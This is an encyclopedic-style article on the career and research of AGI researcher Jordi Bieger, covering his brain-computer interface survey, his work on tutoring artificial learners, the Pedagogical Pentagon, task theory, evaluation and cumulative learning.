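# Jordi Bieger: Career and Research on Artificial General Intelligence

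## Who is Jordi Bieger, and what path did his career take?

Jordi Bieger is a Dutch-trained artificial intelligence researcher who has mainly studied artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and perform a wide range of tasks, including ones its designers did not foresee. He took up the subject in 2013 at Reykjavik University in Iceland and later worked at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. Most of his research concerns how to teach machines that learn, and he called the systematic study of this question artificial pedagogy.

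Bieger is relevant to AI safety mostly because of one four-page paper, *Safe Baby AGI*. In it, Bieger, Thórisson and Wang (2015) argued that the best hope of getting a safe AGI is to educate it properly, starting from the relatively harmless, baby-like state in which any practical system will have to begin.

Bieger's career has involved two Icelandic institutions throughout, the Center for Analysis and Design of Intelligent Agents (CADIA), an AI laboratory at Reykjavik University, and the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines (IIIM), a research institute in the same city. Kristinn R. Thórisson, who supervised Bieger's doctoral work, is a professor of computer science at the university and IIIM's founding director. He is also the institute's managing director, according to IIIM's *Computer Weekly*. Thórisson co-founded the AGI Society, which sponsors the annual AGI conferences where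 Bieger published most of his work.

### Nijmegen and the brain-computer interface survey

Bieger earned a bachelor's and a master's degree in artificial intelligence at Radboud University in Nijmegen. His first publications, all from 2010, were about brain-computer interfaces rather than AGI. These interfaces let people give commands through brain signals, without using their muscles.

The kind he studied relies on flickering lights. When someone looks at a light that flashes twelve times a second, the visual cortex produces an electrical rhythm at the same frequency, called a steady-state visual evoked potential (SSVEP), which electrodes on the scalp can detect. An engineer can therefore show a user several targets that flicker at different frequencies, assign each a command, and use the rhythm to identify which target the user is attending to.

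Zhu, Bieger and colleagues (2010) noticed that builders of flicker-based brain-computer interfaces seldom explained their choice of flicker, and compared the options across fifty-seven papers in *A Survey of Stimulation Methods Used in SSVEP-Based BCIs*. The four authors' affiliations included Radboud and Philips Research in Eindhoven. Systems with LEDs had a median speed of 42 bits per minute, against about 35 for simple shapes on a computer screen and 26 for alternating patterns such as checkerboards. They treated these figures as only a rough guide, since the systems differed in many other ways and most papers reported no speed. Most systems flickered at low or medium frequencies, where the brain's response is strongest, but flicker between about 15 and 25 times a second can provoke epileptic seizures. They recommended more work on frequencies above 30 flashes a second.

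*Stimulation Effects in SSVEP-Based BCIs*, a Radboud thesis dated 17 August 2010, studied the same question in the laboratory. Its main finding was that a large difference between the two states of the flicker improves performance but makes the user less comfortable. The subject and date suggest that this is Bieger's master's thesis, but his authorship is unconfirmed.

The survey is by far his most cited work in the only count that allows a comparison. In June 2026, Rankless' *Jordi Bieger*, a profile compiled from the bibliographic database OpenAlex, listed 447 citations for it, counting only citing papers that had themselves been cited. A 2017 magazine article on AI evaluation had 12, and a 2014 conference paper on generating test problems for machine learners had 3. The profile omits all of his papers from the AGI conferences, but those would have to be very widely cited to close the gap,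 so more researchers probably know Bieger's name from his work on flickering lights than from his work on AGI.

### Reykjavik, 2013 to 2018

He moved to Iceland in the spring of 2013 to study AGI. According to *Artificial Pedagogy*, IIIM's public notice of his thesis proposal, he worked briefly at the institute before beginning his doctorate that autumn under Thórisson. Bieger's papers from these years list him under CADIA. Thórisson and Deon Garrett, another early co-author, are also listed under IIIM.

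Thórisson's group suited someone who wanted to work on teaching machines. It had built AERA, a system that, according to Thórisson's *Selected Publications & Presentations*, starts from a small amount of code written by its designers, a "seed", and builds up models of the world from experience. In one demonstration, an AERA agent watched two people hold a mock television interview about recycling and learned to take part in such a conversation, gestures included, with a vocabulary of 100 words and no grammar supplied beforehand. Such a machine learns nearly everything it knows after it is switched on, so it matters what its early experience contains and who chooses it. Thórisson lists teaching methods for artificial learners among the topics he and his collaborators use AERA to study.

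Bieger's first AGI paper, *Raising AI: Tutoring Matters*, appeared in 2014 at the start of that year's AGI conference proceedings. The next conference, AGI-15, was the eighth in the series and took place in Berlin from 22 to 25 July 2015. Bieger co-chaired its programme committee, which selects the papers, and edited the proceedings with the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Alexey Potapov. This was a prominent job for a student less than two years into a doctorate, even in a small field. The proceedings also include two of his papers, *Safe Baby AGI* and one on environments for testing AI systems.

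On 29 October 2015, Bieger publicly defended his thesis proposal at Reykjavík University. At this stage, partway through a doctorate, a committee examines the student's plan for the thesis. He proposed a theory of how to teach artificial learners, including a framework of teaching methods and a way to evaluate both learners and teachers. Two of the three committee members already had connections to the project. Pei Wang had just written *Safe Baby AGI* with Bieger and Thórisson. Eric Nivel worked on self-programming systems, the approach behind AERA, and later commented on one of the group's papers. The third member, Marjan Sirjani, worked in another area of computer science. Reykjavík University's *PhD Defences* lists her as supervisor of two theses on modelling and verifying real-time systems.

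Funding for this research came mainly from Icelandic sources. In *Safe Baby AGI*, Bieger and colleagues acknowledged support from the university's School of Computer Science and a Centers of Excellence grant from Iceland's Science & Technology Policy Council. *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory* (2016), which Bieger wrote with Thórisson, Thröstur Thorarensen, Jóna S. Sigurðardóttir and Bas Steunebrink, had the same funders, plus the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies.

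### Collaborators

dblp's *Jordi Bieger*, his entry in a standard index of computer science publications, contains nine papers on AI from 2014 to 2019, leaving aside a preprint of one of them and the proceedings he edited. Thórisson is a co-author of all nine. This makes it hard to separate the student's ideas from the supervisor's, but the order of names gives a hint. Bieger comes first on four: *Raising AI*, *Safe Baby AGI*, *The Pedagogical Pentagon* (2017) and *Task Analysis for Teaching Cumulative Learners* (2018). All four are about teaching or educating a machine. On the other five, which deal with tasks, evaluation and the nature of learning, someone else comes first. Thórisson leads *Towards Flexible Task Environments* (2015), the task theory paper and *Cumulative Learning* (2019). Garrett leads *Tunable and Generic Problem Instance Generation* (2014), and José Hernández-Orallo leads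 *A New AI Evaluation Cosmos* (2017), the magazine article, which has nine authors.

| Collaborator | Affiliation at the time | Papers with Bieger |
|---|---|---|
| Kristinn R. Thórisson | Reykjavik University (CADIA) and IIIM | All nine |
| Pei Wang | Temple University, Philadelphia | *Safe Baby AGI* (2015); *Cumulative Learning* (2019) |
| Deon Garrett | Reykjavik University (CADIA) and IIIM | *Raising AI* (2014); *Tunable and Generic Problem Instance Generation* (2014); *Towards Flexible Task Environments* (2015) |
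| Bas Steunebrink | IDSIA, an AI laboratory in Switzerland | *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory* (2016); *The Pedagogical Pentagon* (2017) |
| José Hernández-Orallo | Technical University of Valencia, Spain | *A New AI Evaluation Cosmos* (2017) |

Several of these co-authors shared a view of their field. Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson complained in a position paper, which Bieger did not co-write, that artificial intelligence and cognitive science had both started out to explain intelligence but had since all but abandoned that goal for something narrower. Steunebrink also came to a position on safety much like Bieger's. According to the Future of Life Institute, researchers in his project EXPAI would teach and test a machine in complex, unforeseen environments rather than trust a mathematical proof alone. He asked how to grow an agent "from baby beginnings" so that it ends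 up with robust understanding and proper values.

### Delft and the MOOD platform

In June 2018 the AGI-18 proceedings, edited by Iklé, Franz and colleagues (2018), listed Bieger on the programme committee under Reykjavik University. From July his papers carry an affiliation with Delft University of Technology, but he kept ties with Iceland, continuing to publish with Thórisson.

His job at Delft was in a different area. TU Delft's *MSc. J.E. Bieger*, an undated biography, describes him as an AI researcher working on the Massive Open Online Deliberation platform, or MOOD, and the online-course provider edX gives the same account. MOOD was meant to be a website where large numbers of people could debate a public question and reach a joint judgement. Verdiesen, Dignum and Van Den Hoven (2018) explain in *Measuring moral acceptability in E-deliberation* that they wanted to build it because online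 participation, even when it works well, produces results that people accept but that may not be morally sound. They wanted a guided process that would also identify the morally acceptable options.

These three had designed the platform before Bieger worked on it, and he is not an author of either of the papers that present it. The first prototype came out of a ten-week student project at Delft, which *MOOD*, by Verdiesen, Cligge and colleagues, describes in some detail. The paper's running example is a ban on polluting vehicles in a city centre. Residents may welcome the ban because they want cleaner air, while shop owners may oppose it. There is also the question of whether it is right for a city to shut out customers and suppliers, which counting supporters will not answer.

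A debate on the prototype went through four stages. First, a user submitted a proposal, preferably as an open question, and had four weeks to collect enough votes, provisionally ten, to open the debate. Participants then argued for and against the alternatives, and had to attach a web source to the facts behind each argument. If enough participants reported a fact as wrong, a randomly chosen panel checked it and could pass it on to experts. In the third stage, participants ranked the alternatives, and the software compared these in pairs to find the one the group preferred. They also answered moral questions about each alternative, such as whether it would lead to some people being treated differently from others. The last stage reported the results.

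The moral questions were the weakest part of the design. The students had taken them from an established psychological questionnaire and reworded them after testers had trouble understanding them. They acknowledged that the new wording needed validation, which they had not attempted in this proof of concept. It is unclear whether Bieger worked on this problem or on another part of the platform, since his biographies describe MOOD's aims but not his own tasks.

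### The doctorate and the years after 2019

It is also unclear whether Bieger completed his doctorate. edX's *Jordi Bieger*, online in June 2026, and the Delft biography, online in November 2026, both call him a "final-year PhD candidate" at Reykjavik University. Neither is dated, and universities often leave such texts unchanged for years. Both were written after he had moved to Delft, so they probably date from 2018 or later, at least five years after he began his doctorate.

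Bieger was not in Reykjavík University's list of doctoral defences as of March 2026, but the list is incomplete. It has no computer science entries for 2017, 2019 or 2020, and 2019 and 2020 are among the years when a final-year candidate of 2018 or 2019 would most likely have finished. Thórisson names two doctoral theses he supervised, Helgi Páll Helgason's of 2013 and Arash Sheikhlar's of 2024, but he presents them as a selection. Bieger's absence from both lists is weak evidence and does not show that he never finished his doctorate.

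Bieger's latest publication listed on dblp in October 2024 was *Cumulative Learning*, from the 2019 AGI conference. The AGI-20 proceedings, edited by Goertzel, Panov and colleagues (2020), list him as a member of the programme committee in May 2020, again under Reykjavik University. No later dated record of a post or publication has been found.

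## How did Bieger propose to teach an artificial learner?

Bieger wanted AI researchers to raise their machines, much as parents raise children. In their 2014 paper *Raising AI*, Bieger, Thórisson and Garrett contrasted this with a typical machine learning project, in which engineers choose one task, work out which features matter for it, and leave the system to learn it largely alone. That works when the engineers know the task in advance, but they have to start again for each new task, and an AGI should cope with tasks its designers never thought of.

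Bieger and his colleagues distinguished a system's realized intelligence, its intelligence at a given moment, from its potential intelligence, the highest level it could reach in its lifetime. A human baby has a great deal of potential but would soon die if left alone. A good upbringing should bring a system closer to its potential, and sooner. If so, a well-raised system needs less potential to reach a given level. Suppose a system reaches half of its potential on its own and four-fifths with good teaching. To reach an intelligence level of 40, it would need a potential of 80 without the teaching but only 50 with it.

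Those numbers are invented, since Bieger and colleagues did not specify a measure of intelligence. Without one, the claim is hard to test. It still has the practical implication that better teaching could partly make up for a weaker learning algorithm.

### Nine tutoring techniques

The paper covers only tutoring, or helping a system learn a new task, which is one of many aspects of raising it. It describes nine tutoring techniques, which place very different demands on the learner.

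| Technique | What the tutor does | What the learner needs |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic rewarding | Adds rewards for promising moves, such as points for capturing a chess piece | The ability to learn from reward and punishment |
| Decomposition | Splits the task into parts and teaches each separately | Memory of earlier parts that survives learning the next one; skill at transferring lessons between parts also helps |
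| Simplification | Starts with easy versions of the whole task and gradually makes them harder | The ability to generalize from easy versions to harder ones |
| Situation selection | Picks the situations to practise, often those the learner gets wrong | Nothing special, though the tutor has to find the weak spots |
| Teleoperation | Takes control of the learner's actions, as a tennis coach moves a pupil's arm | Actions that the tutor can control directly, and the ability to reproduce them later |
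| Demonstration | Performs the task as an example | The ability to recognize the tutor's actions and map them onto its own |
| Coaching | Gives instructions during the task | A shared language, and a way to turn instructions into actions |
| Explanation | Describes how to approach the task beforehand, perhaps by analogy | Everything coaching requires, plus stronger language skills, a good memory and relevant prior knowledge |
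| Cooperation | Does the task together with the learner at first | Much the same as simplification, decomposition and demonstration, which it combines |

Decomposition and simplification are easy to confuse because both give the learner a series of easier tasks. Bieger and colleagues suggested an intuitive way to tell them apart. A learner that generalizes very well might do a decent job of the full task after mastering a simplified version, but not after mastering a single part. For example, someone who has played chess on a small board has some idea of how to play on a full one, but someone who has only practised opening moves cannot finish a game.

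Few of these techniques were new. Animal trainers had long used simplification under the name of shaping, which the psychologist B. F. Skinner introduced, and roboticists had long taught machines by demonstration. The paper's contribution was to collect the techniques and examine what each requires. These requirements matter because an AGI that starts out knowing almost nothing could not use an explanation, so its first lessons would have to rely on methods like rewards, easy tasks and well-chosen situations.

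### A demonstration with Q-learning

Bieger and colleagues illustrated seven of the nine techniques with a simple program that learns by reinforcement. In reinforcement learning, the learner tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can over time. Their program used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table with one number for every combination of a state (the situation the learner is in) and an action. This number, the Q-value, estimates how much reward will follow from taking that action in that state, with later rewards counting for less. After every step, the program corrects the entry it has just used. In its standard form the rule is:

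new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here s is the state, a is the action, r is the reward that follows, and s′ is the next state. Max Q(s′, a′) is the highest value in the table for any action in that next state. The learning rate α controls how far each new experience shifts the old estimate, and the discount factor γ sets how much value a reward loses with each step of delay.

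In the demonstration, the learning rate was 0.05, the discount factor 0.75 and the reward 100, and every entry in the table started at 0. The exploration rate was 0.25, which normally means the program picks a random action a quarter of the time and the highest-valued action otherwise.

These settings make learning without help very slow. At first all the values are equal, so the learner moves at random. When it first reaches the goal, the value of its last move rises from 0 to 0.05 × 100 = 5, and nothing else in the table changes. If it passes through the same place on the next run, the move before the last gains only 0.05 × 0.75 × 5 = 0.1875. On the third run, the move before that gains about 0.007. The effect of the reward spreads backwards about one move per run and shrinks with distance from the goal. Even the last move needs 14 successes before its value passes 50, half its correct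 value.

The first of three tasks was to navigate a grid of 15 by 15 squares, and the second was a sliding puzzle of 3 by 2 squares. In the third, the learner had to solve the puzzle and navigate a 5 by 5 grid, one after the other. This combination is much harder than it looks, because the table needs entries for every pairing of a puzzle arrangement with a position on the grid. A 3 by 2 puzzle with one gap has 360 reachable arrangements, so with 25 positions there are 9,000 states, compared with 225 on the large grid.

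Bieger and colleagues tried four techniques on both the navigation task and the puzzle:

- For heuristic rewarding, they gave a penalty of 1 for each bad move. A bad move's value falls to −0.05 the first time the learner tries it, so the learner has a reason to avoid that move before it has ever reached the goal.
- For simplification, they began with starting positions close to the goal, and in the navigation task with a small grid too. A learner that starts one move away soon finds the goal by chance. When it later starts two moves away, it only has to reach a square from which it already knows what to do.
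- For situation selection, they found states where the learner still made mistakes and had it practise these one at a time.
- For teleoperation, they forced the learner to make the right moves.

They used demonstration only for navigation, because in the puzzle a tutor who slides a tile changes the board, so the learner can no longer copy the move. On the grid, the tutor went to the learner's square and then took one step towards the goal, and the learner received its distance from the tutor as an extra input. Two Q-learners, each using a different part of the available information, voted on what to do. After training, the learner had to navigate without the tutor. They tried coaching only on the puzzle, where an extra input named the correct move, although the learner still had to find out what each instruction meant. They used decomposition only for the combined task, where the learner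 practised the puzzle and the grid separately.

In every case shown, tutoring reduced the training steps the learner needed to reach optimal behaviour, and each improvement was statistically significant (p < 0.0001). The chart of the results uses a logarithmic scale, which runs from a thousand to a million steps for navigation and from ten thousand to a million for the puzzle. The combined task took on the order of ten million steps.

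The p-values make this evidence for tutoring look stronger than it is. Bieger and colleagues stressed that their work was "not an experimental study", and the chart includes only positive results. They also acknowledged that learning without a tutor sometimes works better. The p-values indicate that these gains were not luck, but they do not measure how often tutoring helps. The untutored learner also reached optimal behaviour eventually, so the demonstration shows only that tutoring can speed up learning. It does not show that a raised system ends up more intelligent than one left to itself, unless the system has too little time to reach the same level alone.

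Bieger and his colleagues did not implement explanation or cooperation. They could have imitated an explanation by writing nearly correct values into the table before training, but this would have skipped the hard part, connecting an explanation with what the learner already knows. They considered cooperation too broad for a single example and partly covered by the others.

### How tutoring can go wrong

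Extra rewards can distract a learner from the real goal. Bieger and colleagues gave the example of a chess player who values captures so highly that he passes up a winning move to take more pieces. The same can happen in Q-learning. Suppose a win is worth 100 points and a capture 30, with the same discount factor of 0.75. Making five captures in a row and then winning is worth about 115, compared with 100 for winning at once, so a learner that maximizes its reward will put off the win. If a capture is worth 10 points, the same sequence is worth only about 54. The penalties in the demonstration avoided this problem because the learner could gain nothing by prolonging the task, but they required a tutor who already knew which moves were bad.

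A tutor who changes the task may also teach the wrong thing. A learner that has practised the first part separately expects 100 points for completing it, but the full task gives no reward at that stage. If the second part takes ten more moves, the last move of the first part is worth only about 5.6. The learner therefore has to correct the wrong numbers that the separate lessons put in the table before it can rely on them.

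Teleoperation has a similar weakness, because it only works if the right move ends up with a higher value than the alternatives' starting values. On a 15 by 15 grid with the goal in one corner, the best first move from the opposite corner has a true value of only about 0.04. That is enough when all values start at 0, but if they started at 1, the learner would prefer moves it had never tried to the one its tutor had shown it.

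Bieger and colleagues noted that the best way to perform a task is not necessarily the best way to teach it, and later research supports them. In *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions*, Caselles-Dupré, Chetouani and Sigaud (2022) had artificial tutors give demonstrations designed to teach, while learners tried to infer what the tutors meant. This approach substantially improved on standard learning from demonstration, which would treat such demonstrations as imperfect performances.

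Perhaps the most serious practical objection is the amount of the tutor's time that teaching would take. A simulated learner that takes a thousand steps a second completes a million steps in about 17 minutes. If tutoring cut this to ten thousand steps, but a person had to spend one second judging each, the lesson would take almost three hours. Bieger and colleagues recognized that learning in fewer steps could take longer. They suggested that specialized AI systems might do the teaching, and that AGIs might eventually raise other AGIs. This helps only where a competent artificial tutor already exists, as in chess, and an AGI would often face tasks without one.

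Another answer is to get more out of each hour of human help. In *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation*, researchers first taught agents to understand advice, then coached them on new tasks so that they could carry on without the coach. Across puzzle, navigation and locomotion tasks, this required a twentieth of the human supervision that ordinary reinforcement learning did. These tasks are a much better test of coaching than a six-square puzzle, and the result suggests that teaching is still worth pursuing despite the time it takes a tutor, provided it is done efficiently.

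### The Pedagogical Pentagon

*Raising AI* gave no general method for choosing among the nine techniques. According to IIIM, Bieger considered learning complex new things from scratch "virtually intractable without guidance" and planned to develop such a method in his thesis by describing learners and tasks in terms of the properties that matter for teaching.

In *The Pedagogical Pentagon* (2017), Bieger, Thórisson and Steunebrink set out what a science of teaching machines would need to cover. They observed that AI researchers often helped their systems learn, but did so case by case, without a theory of which methods work when. Researchers could not simply apply theories of human education to machines, because artificial minds can differ from one another far more than human minds do. For example, a teacher can assume that a child can follow an analogy, but some machines cannot, so explaining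 things to them by analogy does not help them learn.

The pentagon's five corners are learners, task-environments, testing, training and teaching. A learner has a fairly constant structure, such as its kinds of memory and reasoning, and knowledge that changes, which includes its beliefs, skills and priorities. A task-environment is a task and the surroundings in which the learner must do it. Testing means finding out about the learner by observing its behaviour, and training means changing its knowledge through experience. Teaching draws on the other four, within limits such as time and budget.

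In Bieger's proposal, the teacher uses what it knows to set up a task-environment, and the learner's knowledge changes as it acts there. The teacher then tests the learner and uses its behaviour to adjust the next round of training. If time is short, the teacher can use a single task-environment for both training and testing.

The grid learner from *Raising AI* is simple enough to illustrate one round of this process. Suppose a teacher has 20,000 steps to teach it to take the shortest route from any square.

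1. The teacher looks at the learner. It learns from rewards but has no language, which rules out explanation.
2. The teacher looks at the task-environment. The target is the full grid, but smaller grids and closer starting points are available for practice.
3. Training begins next to the goal and moves outwards.
4. For a test, the teacher switches off the random moves, places the learner on each square and counts its steps. It turns out to take detours from one corner.
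5. The teacher has to decide what to do about the detours. If the learner has had too little practice in that corner, it should start there more often. If an extra reward is luring it off course, more practice will only reinforce the habit, and the teacher should remove the reward. Either way, the teacher should test the whole grid again afterwards, because training can also undo earlier progress.

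Test results are harder to interpret when the learner is more capable. Bieger and colleagues pointed out that such a learner may fail a test because it lacks the skill, misunderstood the instructions, or did not care about doing well.

The teacher may also be wrong about the learner. Their example is a chess teacher who does not know that his pupil is deaf. He will probably explain things aloud, notice that this is not working and try something else. They wanted a theory that could be used to predict these events and to work out what the teacher should have done given what he knew.

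The pentagon is a framework for organizing research rather than a full theory, and it makes no tested predictions. The teacher of the grid learner cannot use it to work out how far from the goal to begin, or how many of the 20,000 steps to spend on tests. Bieger and colleagues acknowledged this, calling a full theory vastly beyond the scope of their paper. They hoped researchers could make progress by studying one corner at a time while holding the others fixed. The paper contains no experiments, although *Raising AI* had announced plans to try the nine techniques on harder tasks with a system that aspired to general intelligence.

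### Curriculum learning and machine teaching

Other researchers had approached the same problem more mathematically. In *On educating machine learners*, Leu and Tang (2019) trace the idea of educating machines to Alan Turing's 1950 paper on computing and intelligence. They date the modern research to 2009, when Yoshua Bengio and colleagues introduced curriculum learning. This method trains a neural network mostly on easy examples at first, then gradually increases the share of harder ones until the network is learning from the full mixture. For instance, Bengio's group taught a network to recognize geometrical shapes by starting with shapes that varied little.

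This is much the same as Bieger's simplification, and *Raising AI* cites the 2009 paper as earlier work. Bengio gave a keynote at the 2014 AGI conference on the morning of 2 August, and *Raising AI* was on the programme that afternoon, according to the AGI Conference's *Schedule* (2014).

A curriculum fixed in advance does not adjust to the learner's progress. Self-paced learning, a later variant, chooses examples according to what the learner currently finds easy. The pentagon's loop between testing and training also adjusts teaching to the learner's progress, but it is meant for any kind of learner and lesson, whereas most of the work that Leu and Tang review concerns the order of examples for neural networks.

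Machine teaching is more exact. In the version that Zhu published in 2015, the teacher knows the model θ* that the learner should end up with and looks for a set of training examples D that will produce it. If θ̂ is the model the learner actually derives from D, the teacher tries to minimize:

‖θ̂ − θ*‖² + η‖D‖₀

The first term measures how far the learner ends up from the target. The second adds a penalty of η for each example, so that the teacher prefers short lessons. Unlike anything in the pentagon, this is a problem that a computer can try to solve. But it assumes that the teacher knows the learner's algorithm and has a precise description of the desired result, and for a general-purpose system it may have neither. Leu and Tang note that the first assumption can sometimes be relaxed, since one automated teacher used evolutionary search to find an optimal training set without knowing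 how its learner worked.

Researchers have also applied this approach to the kind of learner Bieger used. *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning* examines how much teaching a Q-learner needs when the teacher guides it through rewards, and how that amount depends on the teacher's control over the environment. In effect, it analyzes heuristic rewarding mathematically, which Bieger had illustrated with one penalty and two small tasks.

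There is little sign that Bieger's proposals shaped any of this work. The only clear case of outside use found is a paper on music-reading software in the *Proceedings of the 1st International Workshop on Reading Music Systems* (2023). It uses his group's framework to propose a "pedagogy for learning machines", in which people would learn how to teach such software by seeing how it responds to their corrections. OpenAERA, the project that continues Thórisson's AERA system, includes *Raising AI* among the key papers on its *Publications* list but leaves out *The Pedagogical Pentagon*.

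## How did he propose to describe tasks and test general-purpose systems?

Bieger and his colleagues thought AI needed a general theory of tasks. Researchers mostly pick tasks case by case, so when one system plays a board game well and another answers questions well, nobody can say which achievement is greater or what either implies about performance on a third task. Teachers have the same problem, because they need to know which tasks are alike and which are harder to put lessons in a sensible order.

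In *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory*, Thórisson, Bieger and their co-authors compared AI with aeronautics. An engineer designing an airliner can change the wind speed or the angle of descent in a simulation and knows what each change means physically, so the aircraft's response is easy to interpret. AI researchers have no comparable set of well-understood quantities to vary.

They preferred to test each system on tasks that suit it and then work out how those tasks relate to each other, rather than give every system the same test. They thought no single test could suit all systems and also tell every pair of them apart. A standard set of tests would also soon go out of date, and the systems that did best on it would be those that specialized in it, which is the opposite of general intelligence.

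### A theory of tasks

Their definitions start with a world, which consists of variables, their possible values, a starting state, rules that turn each state into the next, and any relations that always hold. An environment is the part of the world that matters for some purpose. An agent has a controller, which is the AI system itself, and a body, which is a list of the variables the controller can read and a list of those it can set.

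A problem specifies a starting state, goal states to reach and failure states to avoid. It becomes a task when someone assigns it to an agent, and how the agent learns of it is part of the task. A planning program usually receives a description of the goal at the start, while a reinforcement learner only receives rewards along the way, so the two have different tasks even when the problem is the same.

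With a full theory, researchers could compare tasks, describe them at different levels of abstraction, break them into parts and build new ones. They could also estimate the time and energy a task requires and measure properties such as how much the agent can observe and how late its feedback arrives.

The paper's example is a car on a frictionless surface. It starts at position 2 and has to reach position 10 within 5 seconds, with 10 joules of fuel and a maximum power of 10 joules per second. At full power it runs out of fuel after one second and coasts the rest of the way, arriving after 2.863 seconds. At 0.15 joules per second it has 8.52 joules left on arrival but takes 9.865 seconds, almost twice the time allowed. A better plan, calculated from the same equations, is to use full power for about 0.27 seconds and then coast, which gets the car there on time and uses only about 2.7 joules.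 A researcher could then add friction, hills or a faulty sensor and calculate how the best plan changes.

Calculations like these are practical only for small tasks, so Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues hoped to estimate the properties of large tasks from those of their parts. One property is the share of possible action sequences that solve the task, which indicates how likely an agent acting at random is to succeed. When tasks follow one another, these shares multiply. For example, if a combination lock has four dials of ten digits, a random setting has a 1 in 10 chance of being right on each dial and a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right on all four.

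The lock also shows that this measure ignores feedback. If each dial clicked at the right digit, a learner that noticed the clicks would need at most 40 tries instead of up to 10,000, but the chance of opening the lock at random would stay the same. A useful measure of difficulty would have to account for feedback as well as the chance of random success, and the paper leaves open how to combine them.

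The group also worked on software for generating tasks. In 2014 Garrett, Bieger and Thórisson presented an adjustable generator of problems that give a learner several objectives at once. Two years later, the task theory paper cited it among methods too abstract to relate easily to real tasks. The group's 2015 paper on flexible task-environments called for a framework that would let people or programs easily construct tasks and variants of them. Thórisson also lists FraMoTEC (2016), a framework for building modular task-environments to evaluate adaptive control systems.

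Other researchers were also building tools for creating tasks. *A New AI Evaluation Cosmos* (Hernández-Orallo, Baroni and colleagues, 2017) described several new platforms, most of which presented tasks as observations, actions and rewards. A shared format makes it easier to run many systems on many tasks, but it does not show how the tasks are related.

### What to measure besides performance

Bieger was the first author of two workshop papers on how to use such tasks. In *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues objected that most tests measured performance at a single moment, even though a general-purpose system has to change as it learns. They wanted evaluators to measure adaptivity, robustness and understanding as well. They also thought researchers measuring performance focused too much on accuracy and too little on the time, energy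 and prior knowledge a system needs.

Bieger and his colleagues wrote performance as P(X, A, K), where X is the task, A is the fixed part of the system and K is its current knowledge. Training changes K, so an evaluator can train a system on one task, test it on another, and compare the result with that of a copy trained only on the second task. The evaluator can also check whether the new training has damaged older skills.

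One of their measures, which applies directly to teaching, adds the time a learner spends on a preparatory task to the time they then need for the real one. Suppose a learner needs 100 hours to learn a task directly. If practicing the parts for 30 hours reduces this to 60, the total is 90 hours and the practice was worthwhile. If it only reduces this to 80, the total is 110 hours, and the teacher should have skipped the practice even though it helped.

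To measure robustness, an evaluator could gradually add noise, distractions or faults and plot how performance declines. Bieger and colleagues warned that a sudden drop to zero could mean that the system broke down or that it sensibly stopped and called for a human. Motivation can also affect scores, since a child left alone with a multiple-choice test might tick the boxes that make the prettiest pattern.

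They did not run any of these tests. Many of their measures depend on a task theory that did not yet exist. For example, they wanted to plot how performance falls as a new task becomes less like the training tasks, which requires a way to measure how different two tasks are.

### Four tests of understanding

Understanding is the hardest of these properties to test, because it concerns what goes on inside the system. In *Evaluating Understanding*, Bieger and Thórisson (2017) took understanding something to mean having accurate models of how its parts relate to each other and to the rest of the world, especially as causes and effects. They proposed four kinds of test and illustrated them with an electronic circuit that adds three binary digits after short delays.

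- **Prediction.** The system has to infer unknown values from known ones, forwards or backwards in time. If the output of an AND gate is 1, for example, both inputs must have been 1.
- **Goal achievement.** The system has to switch on one of the outputs before a deadline while keeping another wire off, and it controls only two of the three inputs. Because of the delays, it must act early enough.
- **Explanation.** The system has to pick out the cause that matters. If one input of an AND gate was on all along and the other has just come on, the second input explains why the output changed.
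- **Re-creation.** The system has to build the thing in a new way, such as an OR gate from one AND gate and three NOT gates.

A system might pass one of these tests without understanding much. Someone who has noticed that the barometer falls before a storm can predict storms, but may also believe that holding the needle in place will prevent them. Bieger and Thórisson thought a system without understanding was unlikely to pass all four. Failure is harder to interpret, because a system with accurate models may be bad at reasoning backwards from effects to causes, or unable to give more than one answer.

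In 2017 the main obstacle to the explanation test was that hardly any AI system could explain itself. Language models now readily explain how an adder works, so the test is easier to give but also easier to pass from memory. Bieger and Thórisson partly anticipated this problem by suggesting questions about altered situations, such as how to play tennis in microgravity, to find out whether the answers came from a causal model or from memorized statements.

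### Cumulative learning

A test of understanding at one moment does not show whether a system can keep adding to what it understands. Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues called this ability cumulative learning. Their paper *Cumulative Learning* defines it as continually integrating new information from many contexts into a single body of knowledge, which the learner also uses to make sense of the new information. The learner must do this without losing or damaging existing skills. If new information contradicts what the learner believes, it should replace whichever is less correct or less useful.

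AI researchers already had names for several related abilities, but the paper argues that each covers only part of this.

| Kind of learning | What it usually involves | How cumulative learning differs |
|---|---|---|
| Multitask learning | Learning several tasks, often at once, with their number fixed in advance | The learner can take up new things at any time, together or in sequence |
| Transfer learning | Using knowledge from one task to help with another, usually just before learning the second | There is no separate transfer step, because the learner stores all knowledge in a form it can reuse |
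| Lifelong learning | Learning an open-ended series of tasks, often finishing one before starting the next | Learning never switches off, even while the learner is using what it knows |

These older approaches also tend to assume that someone tells the learner where one task ends and the next begins. Thórisson and colleagues doubted that the real world has such clear boundaries. They asked whether playing tennis against Roger Federer is a different task from playing against Rafael Nadal, and whether playing doubles or squash is different too.

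The definition is useful mainly because it requires one system to have all of these abilities together. An engineer who builds them separately may find that they do not fit into one design. The paper offers limited evidence that any system had achieved this. Its two examples are Thórisson's AERA and Wang's reasoning system NARS. Thórisson and Wang co-wrote the paper, which contains no new experiment with either system.

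### Automating arrival control

Bieger and Thórisson applied these ideas to air traffic control in *A Task Analysis for Automating Arrival Control* (2018), a 47-page technical report partly funded by Isavia, Iceland's aviation authority. The report examines the job of making sure that aircraft reach the airport with enough time between them. A controller predicts when each aircraft will land, looks for pairs that will land too close together, and asks pilots to speed up or slow down.

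They considered four jobs and scored them from 0 to 10 on criteria such as how easy the job would be to teach and how much data was available. Arrival control came first with 8.5 overall. Resolving conflicts between aircraft in flight scored 8, managing controllers' workload 4, and helping controllers follow new directives 2. Conflict resolution was easier to divide into parts, scoring 7 on that criterion against 5 for arrival control, but the simplest version of arrival control was easier to build, which mattered because the project had limited time.

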